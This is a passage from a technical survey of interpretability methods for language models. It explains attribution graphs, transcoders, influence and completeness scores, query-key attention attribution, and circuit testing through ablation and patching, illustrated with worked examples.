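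In many models, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, so a piece of information fades relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders, which imitate one MLP layer each, need a new feature for each round of amplification. A cross-layer transcoder can cover all the rounds with a single feature because of its extra decoder vectors. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in the per-layer graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced these to features in the first layer, but it left out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers in the per-layer graph. If the same reinforcement happens in the original model, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism.

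### The local replacement model

Substituting the reconstruction for every MLP output gives a replacement model that can run by itself. Its errors compound, because a mistake at one layer changes what all later layers read. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model, with a dictionary (the full set of learned features) of 10 million. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. They had left out the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Still, a model that disagrees half the time is no basis for explaining a particular prediction, so they build a corrected version for each prompt:

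1. Run the original model on the prompt and record every activation, attention weight and normalisation divisor.
2. Compute the active features from the recorded activations, and put the reconstruction m̂(l) in place of each MLP output m(l).
3. At every layer and token position, add the error m(l) − m̂(l) as a constant.
4. Fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their recorded values.

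This local replacement model reproduces all the original model's activations and logits on the prompt. The match isn't evidence that the features are good, because a dictionary with no features would match equally well, with each MLP's entire output in the error term. The match also doesn't show that the original model uses the same mechanism, and testing that requires interventions.

The steps above do make every feature's input a simple sum. At any token position, the residual stream now consists of token vectors, decoder vectors scaled by their activations, and error vectors. On its way to a later feature, each of these passes only through fixed linear operations. The residual stream carries it forward unchanged, an attention head multiplies it by A(i,j) W(O)W(V) with A(i,j) now constant, and a normalisation layer divides it by a constant. The later feature takes the dot product of its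 encoder vector with the total, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Leaving aside constant bias terms, the input to a feature t is therefore

input(t) = Σₛ edge(s → t),

with one term for each earlier node s. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that turns this input into an activation. In the original model, MLP layers lie along these routes, and their response to one vector depends on all the others, so no such split exists.

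### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

| Node | What it represents | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The vector of a prompt token as it enters the model | No | Yes |
| Feature | An active feature at one layer and token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and position | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of a candidate next token | Yes | No |

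For an edge from feature s to feature t, the weight is

edge(s → t) = a(s) · Σₖ d(s, k)ᵀ J(k → t) e(t).

The sum runs over the layers k that s writes to before t reads, and d(s, k) is the decoder vector of s for layer k. The matrix J(k → t) carries a vector from s's position at layer k to t's position at t's layer. It sums all the paths through attention heads and the residual stream, with attention weights held fixed. For token and error nodes, the node's own vector replaces the scaled decoder vectors.

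As an example with invented numbers, suppose a source feature at "Dallas" has an activation of 2 and can reach a target feature at "is" through only one attention head. The head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5. Its output-value matrix maps the source feature's decoder vector to a vector whose dot product with the target feature's encoder vector is 3. The edge between the two features then has weight 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. This weight measures the direct effect. A route through a third feature would appear in the graph as two edges.

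*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an efficient way to compute these weights. One backward pass from a feature, with gradients blocked at the MLP layers and the fixed quantities, gives the weight of every edge leading into it. The total computation therefore grows with the number of active features. The software creates output nodes for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if fewer are enough to account for 95 percent of the probability.

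Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph contains a path to this output from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position in the acronym. These activate features that combine the letters, which raise the score of "DAG". The word features also have direct edges to the output.

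Part of each edge weight doesn't depend on the prompt. For features at the same position, this fixed part is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors. A single graph of the whole model built from these fixed weights would connect almost every pair of features, including pairs that are never active together, because millions of features share the same residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues compared the fixed weights with activity on about 150 million tokens and found that, even among the largest positive weights, a considerable proportion connected features that were never active at the same time. Weighting the connections by how often both features are active helps, but it can hide a feature that keeps another one off. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task also helps, and on two-digit addition most of the remaining connections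 made sense.

### Influence

A node with no direct edge to the output can still strongly affect it through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by the total strength of all their paths to the output.

They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total entering the same node, so that each node's incoming shares sum to one. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying the shares along a path gives its strength, and the entries of Aⁿ are the summed strengths of all paths with n edges. The total over all lengths is

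B = A + A² + A³ + …

The graph has no loops, so the series ends at its longest path. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I, the identity matrix. The series starting with I is therefore the inverse of I − A, which gives

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Take a small graph with one token x, two features, two error nodes and one output:

| Target | Incoming weights | Shares |
|---|---|---|
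| Output | 6 from f2, 2 from f1, 2 from error 1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| f2 | 3 from f1, 1 from x | 0.75, 0.25 |
| f1 | 4 from x, 1 from error 2 | 0.80, 0.20 |

The output row of B then adds up as follows:

| Source | Paths with one edge | Two edges | Three edges | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f2 | 0.60 | – | – | 0.60 |
| f1 | 0.20 | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 | – | 0.65 |
| x | – | 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.31 | 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.36 | 0.67 |
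| Error 1 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.20 |
| Error 2 | – | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 | 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.09 | 0.13 |

Feature f1 ranks above f2 because it also supplies most of f2's input, even though its direct edge to the output is only a third as strong. The token x has the most influence, although it has no direct edge to the output. The two error nodes have a combined influence of 0.33. If the graph has several output nodes, a node's influence is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

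Taking absolute values hides cancellation. If one feature adds 5 to a node and another subtracts 5, they cancel, but both count as strong influences. Influence measures how involved a node is, but not whether it raised or lowered the output.

### Completeness, replacement and pruning

Every path to the output starts at a token or at an error node, so their influences always sum to one. The replacement score is the tokens' share, 0.67 in the example. The completeness score looks at each node separately. It takes the share of the node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages over nodes, weighting each by its influence. With a weight of 1 for the output itself, the example gives

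(1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 1.00 + 0.65 × 0.80) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.65) = 0.85.

Completeness is the more lenient score because it counts partial explanations. If errors supply a fifth of the input to every node, completeness is 0.80 regardless of the graph's depth. But a path of three edges retains only 0.80³, or about 0.51, of the influence, and the rest comes from errors.

The pruning algorithm first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, 80 percent by default. In the example, the five influences sum to 2.25, and x, f1 and f2 together make up 85 percent of that, so the algorithm keeps these three and removes the error nodes. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges until they make up 98 percent of the total score. These settings typically reduce the number of edges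 by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable.

To measure the loss, they recompute the scores with the removed nodes counted as errors. On a prompt that asks for another acronym, completeness fell as follows:

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
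| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses very little. Smaller graphs lose more, and the smallest leaves over 40 percent of its nodes' weighted input unexplained. Removing a node in the middle of a path is especially damaging. If we removed f2 from the small example and counted its contribution as error, the replacement score would drop from 0.67 to 0.16, because x could then reach the output only through f1's weak direct edge.

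The raw graphs in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) contain 600 to 5,000 features per prompt. Keeping only enough features to retain 95 percent of the influence reduces this to 200 to 700. For longer prompts, computing the full graph can take too much memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential features, which the software finds by updating its estimate of influence as it works backwards from the output.

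A researcher can also get a smaller graph by training the transcoder with a heavier sparsity penalty. In the replication review, Shabalin, Tigges and colleagues report that it works best to combine sparsity with pruning, by training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have and then pruning the graph to size.

### How much the dictionaries capture

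The results below are for the largest dictionaries Ameisen and colleagues trained. The error is the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reconstruct, normalised and averaged over layers.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |

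The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has three times as many features as the other model's and uses more of them on each token, but its reconstruction error is almost twice as large. Larger dictionaries reduced the error in both models, though the gains in graph scores shrank as the dictionaries grew.

Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graphs more than adding features did. Ameisen and colleagues give two direct comparisons, each on a single prompt, with 10 million features of either type:

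| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, on a prompt about capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness, on a prompt completed with "telephone" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score, on the same "telephone" prompt | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Completeness is nearly the same for both graphs, so the per-layer graph explains each step about as well as the other. But its paths have more steps, and each step adds error. As a rough check, raising completeness to the power of the path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, both close to the actual replacement scores. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the agreement may be partly luck.

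Shabalin, Tigges and colleagues likewise found that cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on Llama 3.2 1B and on GPT-2, where the advantage held even with equal numbers of parameters. However, they describe the per-layer results as not dramatically worse. They also tried to improve per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 by training the whole replacement model to match the original's predictions. This reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20 (zero means identical). But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so a replacement that imitates the output better doesn't necessarily give a better graph.

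Ameisen and colleagues set all but the strongest activations to zero in their comparisons, and plain neurons did worst. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this test puts neurons at a disadvantage. After they trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, although the reconstruction of the MLP outputs was still much worse. Neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than graphs from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active. Neurons need no dictionary, so they are a reasonable starting point for a model that has no transcoders.

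### Software, models and cost

Most researchers outside the large companies build these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, which Anthropic released as open source. It computes the graph from a prompt, a model and a set of already trained transcoders. Users can then prune the graph, label nodes in a browser and change feature activations to see the effect on the output. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. On the website Neuronpedia, users can apply the same method to a few models without programming, and they had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the replication review.

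The first version covered two small models. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for these:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Transcoder type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

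Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can also build graphs with attention nodes for one small Qwen model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains new transcoders to apply the method to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images as well as text.

Training the transcoders takes the most compute. In a cross-layer transcoder, every feature needs a decoder vector for each later layer. For a model with L layers, this means roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as in a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, on an H100 (a high-end Nvidia processor), training would take about 210 hours for a dictionary of 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for one of 5 million on the 9-billion-parameter version.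 They argue that cross-layer transcoders still use compute at least as efficiently as per-layer ones, because they need far fewer features to reach the same quality.

*CLT-Forge* is an open-source library for this training. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used it to train a dictionary of about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Training needs the model's activations at every layer for hundreds of millions of tokens, which would have filled about 20 terabytes. Compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes but lost some precision. The library also saves time by looking up only the decoder vectors of active features instead of multiplying by the whole decoder matrix. It passes the finished transcoder to *circuit-tracer* to compute the graphs.

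Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Both are higher than those from the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts differ, so this doesn't show that these dictionaries are better. Training minimises reconstruction error as a stand-in for the replacement score. When Draye and colleagues tried to optimise that score directly, the results were unstable.

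### What error nodes hide

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can label it. The missing part of the MLP output that it represents does have causes, but the graph omits them. In the small example, error 2 may depend entirely on the token x. If so, x has more influence than the 0.67 in the table, which leaves out its influence through error 2.

Sometimes the error nodes contain almost all of the computation that researchers want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware, disguised by scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. The graph showed features related to refusal near the end, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. The transcoder's training data presumably included little text of that kind. Dictionaries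 are likely to fail on unusual prompts, which are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

The same thing can happen on ordinary prompts if the model has changed since the transcoder was trained. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) rewrites a single fact in a model's weights and then builds graphs with the old transcoder. On prompts about the new fact, the median replacement score drops by about 0.3 but completeness drops by only about 0.06, so a researcher who checked only completeness could easily miss the problem. Neither score changes much on prompts about neighbouring facts. The edited knowledge apparently ends up in the error nodes, although the graph was meant to locate it. Training the transcoder further on general text did not restore the replacement score.

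### What inactive features hide

Each edge's weight is a product that includes the activation of the feature the edge starts from. If a feature's activation is zero, all the edges from it have zero weight, and the feature is left out of the graph. This keeps the graph manageable, since only a few hundred of the millions of features are active on any token. Leaving out the inactive features also assumes that they don't matter to the answer.

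Inactive features can matter when other features suppress them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names switch them off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from the form of a question and −5 from the features for a well-known athlete. Its total input is −2, which is below the threshold, so it stays inactive and the model answers. The −5 edge may be why the model answered, but the graph omits it because its target is inactive.

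A researcher who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. It is harder to find such features without knowing which ones to look for. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features were active for the invented name, which showed that they were worth tracing for the real one. They also suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on. This would not require a matching prompt, but it would miss features that switch on only when several others are removed together.

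## Explaining why attention moved the information it did

An attribution graph holds attention weights constant, so it can't show why a head attended to one position and not another. On many prompts the choice of position is the crux of the computation, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are essentially useless for those prompts. They give two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

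In one example, the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output. But it doesn't show why the model copied "Sally" rather than another earlier word, such as "visiting" or "sad". Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much smaller models, which have induction heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it.

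The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list and to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model picked 1945 over the other years.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with query-key attribution. The score that a head at position i gives to position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights. If we write M for W(Q)ᵀW(K), the product of the head's query and key matrices, and leave out a constant scaling factor, then

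score(i,j) = x(i)ᵀ M x(j)

A(i,j) = exp(score(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i,k)).

The score depends on two vectors at once, so features at one position can't account for it alone. But a sparse autoencoder can split each vector into active features, a constant bias b and an error e:

x = Σₚ a(p) v(p) + b + e,

where a(p) is the activation of feature p and v(p) is its direction. Multiplying out gives

score(i,j) = Σₚ Σᵣ a(p) a(r) · v(p)ᵀ M v(r) + terms involving b or e,

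with p running over the features at position i and r over those at position j. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and all the terms together add up exactly to the score. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position, so part of the score may reflect position alone.

Suppose the prompt has "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally" and ends at the second "Mary". Haiku continues with "Sue". The table breaks down the attention score that a head at the second "Mary" might give to "Sue". Kamath and colleagues report these features, but the numbers are invented for illustration and omit the bias and error terms. Activations are in brackets.

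| | Key: "token after Mary" (1) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Query: "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.0 |

Two feature pairs supply almost all of the score of 5.0. The head attends to "Sue" because it followed "Mary" earlier and because it is part of an aunt's name. These reasons are independent, since the mixed pairs contribute very little, as they did in Haiku. Summing a row or column gives a single feature's marginal contribution, which is how much the score would fall without that feature. For the "Mary" feature, this is 3.2.

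### Attaching heads to edges

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if the head carried something that mattered. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. This is hard in a transcoder graph, where an edge can span many layers. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information crossing four attention layers can pass through one head or none in each layer. There are 17⁴ − 1 = 83,520 routes that use at least one head, without counting the different positions a route might visit.

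Their solution is to train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. No route can then include more than one head. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, the share carried by head h is

loading(h) = a(s) a(t) · v(t)ᵀ W(O,h) W(V,h) v(s) · A(h,i,j).

A researcher can pick an edge, find the heads with the largest loadings and read the feature pairs behind their scores.

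The drawback is that edges again pass through the MLP layers (using transcoders avoids this), so part of each edge may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried methods that break up or replace the attention layers, but errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the case studies found

The "Aunt Sally" prompt involves two groups of heads. One group attends from "Sally" to the preceding word because first-name features in the query match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. These heads copy the information that the previous token was "Aunt". Another group, at the second "Aunt", gives "Sally" a high score, partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

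To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, which made up between 3 and 10 percent of all heads. They removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. Because the heads could still copy everything at "Sally", this is good evidence that the features affect where the heads attend.

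In the multiple-choice question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features in the keys. The query's constant bias supplies part of the score, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. Features for an upcoming multiple-choice answer raise the score further. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at A or C. They couldn't fully trace the origin of these features because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions. The extended graph explains how the model selected the option marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

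Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. They found no clear evidence that the model computes the true colour and compares it with the stated one, although a person drawing the graph by hand would probably include a node for the true colour. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong inputs from "banana". The answers differed because different attention heads carried those inputs. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another does so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

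The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Here the query contained features for numbers separated by intervals of 5, and again there was no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. A graph with frozen attention would omit this comparison.

### From one prompt to a head's general behaviour

Labels based on a single prompt can be too narrow. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied the multiple-choice head across a large body of text and found that none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. In a sentiment task and a dialogue, the head matched different features in the same general way. The keys marked some content as relevant, and the queries indicated that the model was about to produce that content. Luger and colleagues suspect that this is one general behaviour but aren't fully convinced.

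Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Its feature pairs suggest that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. It also links the parts of long words to each other and newlines to earlier newlines.

Sometimes the attended token is irrelevant and only the features stored at its position matter. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head at "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", gave an attention weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that position from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. A token graph would have shown the edge from "a" but not these features, leaving the edge unexplained. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, so the head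 apparently responds to places that don't belong together.

### Too many pairs, and too many heads

With 100 active features at each position, plus a bias and an error, a single attention score is the sum of 102² = 10,404 terms. The model computes such a score for every head and every pair of positions. Researchers usually read only the largest terms, which works if a few dominate. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that attention can depend on the balance of many positive and negative interactions, for which there is no readable description yet.

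One way to avoid the long list is to choose the property in advance. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) pair each query with a key that matches it on one property and a key that doesn't, keeping everything else the same. The average difference between the two cases isolates the few directions that the head uses to compare that property. They can then calculate how much of an attention score these directions explain. But the researcher has to guess the right property, and in small trained models the method recovered the correct number of directions only when the head had enough dimensions to store each property separately.

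The same information can also move through many heads. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" and found that it took more than forty heads to account for 80 percent of the connection from the "large" features to the answer "small". They then trained the model further with a penalty on attention, until only 0.22 percent of its attention edges remained active. Its prediction loss hardly changed (from 3.48 to 3.50), and five heads now accounted for the same share of the connection. Over ten graphs, explaining 90 percent of an edge took on average 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model, and computing the attributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the simpler graph describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

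Heads can also compensate for one another, as McGrath and colleagues found when they disabled whole layers. Kamath and colleagues suspect this is why they had to alter so many heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

It is less clear whether a single behaviour can be so spread out that no individual head makes sense. Luger and colleagues said in May 2026 that they suspected this but had no confirmed example in a real language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), published that October, splits up the weights of an entire attention layer without treating heads as units. Most of the components it finds span several heads, including for behaviour as simple as attending to the previous token. This is direct evidence that behaviours are distributed across heads, although a distributed behaviour can still be recognisable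 in each head.

### Competition between positions

Softmax compares each position's score with the scores of all the others, so a high score doesn't guarantee a high attention weight. In the invented example, "Sue" scored 5. If the only other positions scored 3 and 1, its weight would be 0.87. If the position that scored 3 had scored 5 instead, the weight of "Sue" would drop to 0.50. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the weights, so a feature pair that contributes equally at every position explains none of the attention, however large its contribution.

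Query-key attribution can be repeated for the competing positions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind when it isn't, by scoring the first kind higher. Studying one pair of positions at a time would never reveal this.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) measures effects on the attention weight itself. Its method, ACC++, needs no sparse autoencoder. It splits the residual stream by the component that wrote each part, and then by the directions that the head's matrix M responds to. It estimates how much each piece affects the weight, then removes the most important pieces one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become edges in the graph,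 and the method repeats for any earlier heads that wrote them.

An earlier version used a linear approximation of softmax and defined the pieces less precisely. On a task where Gemma 2 2B must supply the right name, the new version reduced the average graph from 7,086 edges to 215. The edges are harder to label than features. A language model wrote a description of each edge, and Franco and colleagues tested whether the description matched the edge's strongest examples better than it matched random text. The descriptions passed this test for 63 percent of edges in GPT-2 Small, but only 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B.

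For the Dallas prompt, their graph of Gemma 2 2B identifies a head in layer 18 that attends from "is" to "Dallas" and brings back "Austin". An MLP layer just before that head adds the information at "is" that directs it to "Dallas". Their account of the graph doesn't mention Texas, but this isn't evidence of a shortcut, because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer's output and could miss a Texas step there.

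### Attention in public tools

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added attention nodes for the model Qwen3-1.7B to Neuronpedia. The nodes come from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University whose Complete Replacement Models use transcoders for the MLP layers and low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) for the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) explains that Lorsa learns to predict an attention layer's output with many small heads, few of which are active at once. Each head writes in a single direction, so it can serve as a node with its own label.

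When a user selects one of these nodes, the software lists the features that contributed most to its attention from one position to another. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the list includes marginal contributions and contributions from query-key pairs.

Lorsa's small heads learn their own query and key weights, so the listed features explain the attention of the replacement heads, and the original heads may attend for other reasons. Luger and colleagues add that a behaviour such as copying any earlier token needs many output directions, so Lorsa splits it into many nodes even if it is a single operation in the model.

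*HeadVis* works with the original heads. For any two positions, it can list the feature pairs that contribute to a head's score and the features that the head copied. Anthropic released the interface as open source and a specification for the server that computes these lists, but users have to build the server for their own model. Franco and colleagues also released their code, with a dashboard that shows each edge's description and the text examples behind it.

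## Testing whether an extracted edge is real

Most edges in the graphs above come from attribution, so researchers still have to test them by intervening in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

### Ablation, patching and path patching

Many of these tests use GPT-2 Small and indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers measure the margin, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John").

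Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its value with another, to see whether the margin falls. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over many prompts, and resampling uses its value from some other prompt. Activation patching uses the value from a chosen counterfactual prompt that differs from the original in one respect. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. If patching in a head's output from this prompt moves the margin towards "John", the head carries information that helps to decide between the names.

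The value used to replace a neuron's activation can reverse the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those values typically deviate by only 0.12 from an average magnitude of about 2.5. The model needs this nearly constant signal, and zero is far outside its normal range. A graph that labelled these neurons "Paris" would therefore be wrong, even though it would pass the usual comparison with random neurons.

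Patching from a real prompt keeps each value within its normal range, but the combination of old and new values may still be unusual. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three models two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz then copied in the values of 12 selected neurons from a question that asks only for the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across all questions and models, while patching random neurons never did. However, values from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85 to 92 percent of the final answer's lead over the intermediate answer in the median case, depending on the model. The matching values removed 152 to 189 percent, reversing the lead. Part of the effect is therefore general disruption, and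 only the rest is evidence that the neurons carry the intermediate answer.

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it, so it measures a total effect. Path patching isolates one edge by changing only what a target component t receives from a source s. This is possible because t's input is a sum:

original input(t) = c(s) + everything else

patched input(t) = c′(s) + everything else

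Here c(s) is the source's contribution on the original prompt and c′(s) is its contribution on the counterfactual one. If a head contributes 2 to a target whose input is 5, and would contribute −1 on the counterfactual prompt, the patched input is 5 − 2 + (−1) = 2. The researcher holds the components between s and t at their original values and recomputes t and everything after it. If the margin changes, t uses s's direct contribution. If the margin changes only under ordinary patching, s influences it by some other route.

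### Searching for circuits automatically

A circuit in this literature is a subgraph of a network's computation graph, meaning a set of its nodes and edges (*MIB*, 2025). GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, so researchers have automated the search for circuits.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, reviews the main methods. ACDC, from 2023, removes edges step by step, substituting counterfactual values, and restores an edge if its removal changes the output by more than a threshold. This takes a great many runs of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge from a few forward and backward passes:

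estimated effect = (c′(s) − c(s)) · (gradient of the margin with respect to input(t)).

Edge attribution patching (EAP) treats the response as a straight line, so it fails where the response levels off. Suppose the margin rises one for one with an input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching the input from 3 to 0 lowers the margin by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP predicts no change. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. The average slope between 3 and 0 is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the correct drop of 1.

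Newer methods learn which edges to keep. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single pruning policy on 12 tasks, then applied it to seven others. The policy found largely faithful circuits for those seven without a new search, but searching separately for each task still gave smaller circuits and took less compute.

*MIB* is a benchmark with a public leaderboard and a private test set. Any method can reproduce the model's output better by keeping more edges, so the benchmark scores each method by the area under its curve of faithfulness against circuit size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well.

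### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when the rest of the model carries no useful information about the prompt. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, uses a common formula:

faithfulness = [Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)] / [Y(original) − Y(corrupted)].

Y is the margin, or another measure of the behaviour. Y(circuit) is its value when every edge outside the circuit carries its counterfactual value, and Y(corrupted) is its value when all edges do. For example, if the margin is 3 for the original model, −3 for the corrupted one and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is (2.4 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 5.4/6 = 0.9. If the original and corrupted margins are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value, so prompts where the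 model has no clear preference can distort an average.

The size of a circuit depends heavily on how faithful it has to be. Elimadi trained GPT-2 Small further on web text and ranked its edges for the IOI task with EAP-IG:

| Faithfulness required | Edges needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 |

The last circuit contains about half of all the edges in the model. A second copy of the model, trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, needed only 2,000 edges to reach 95 percent.

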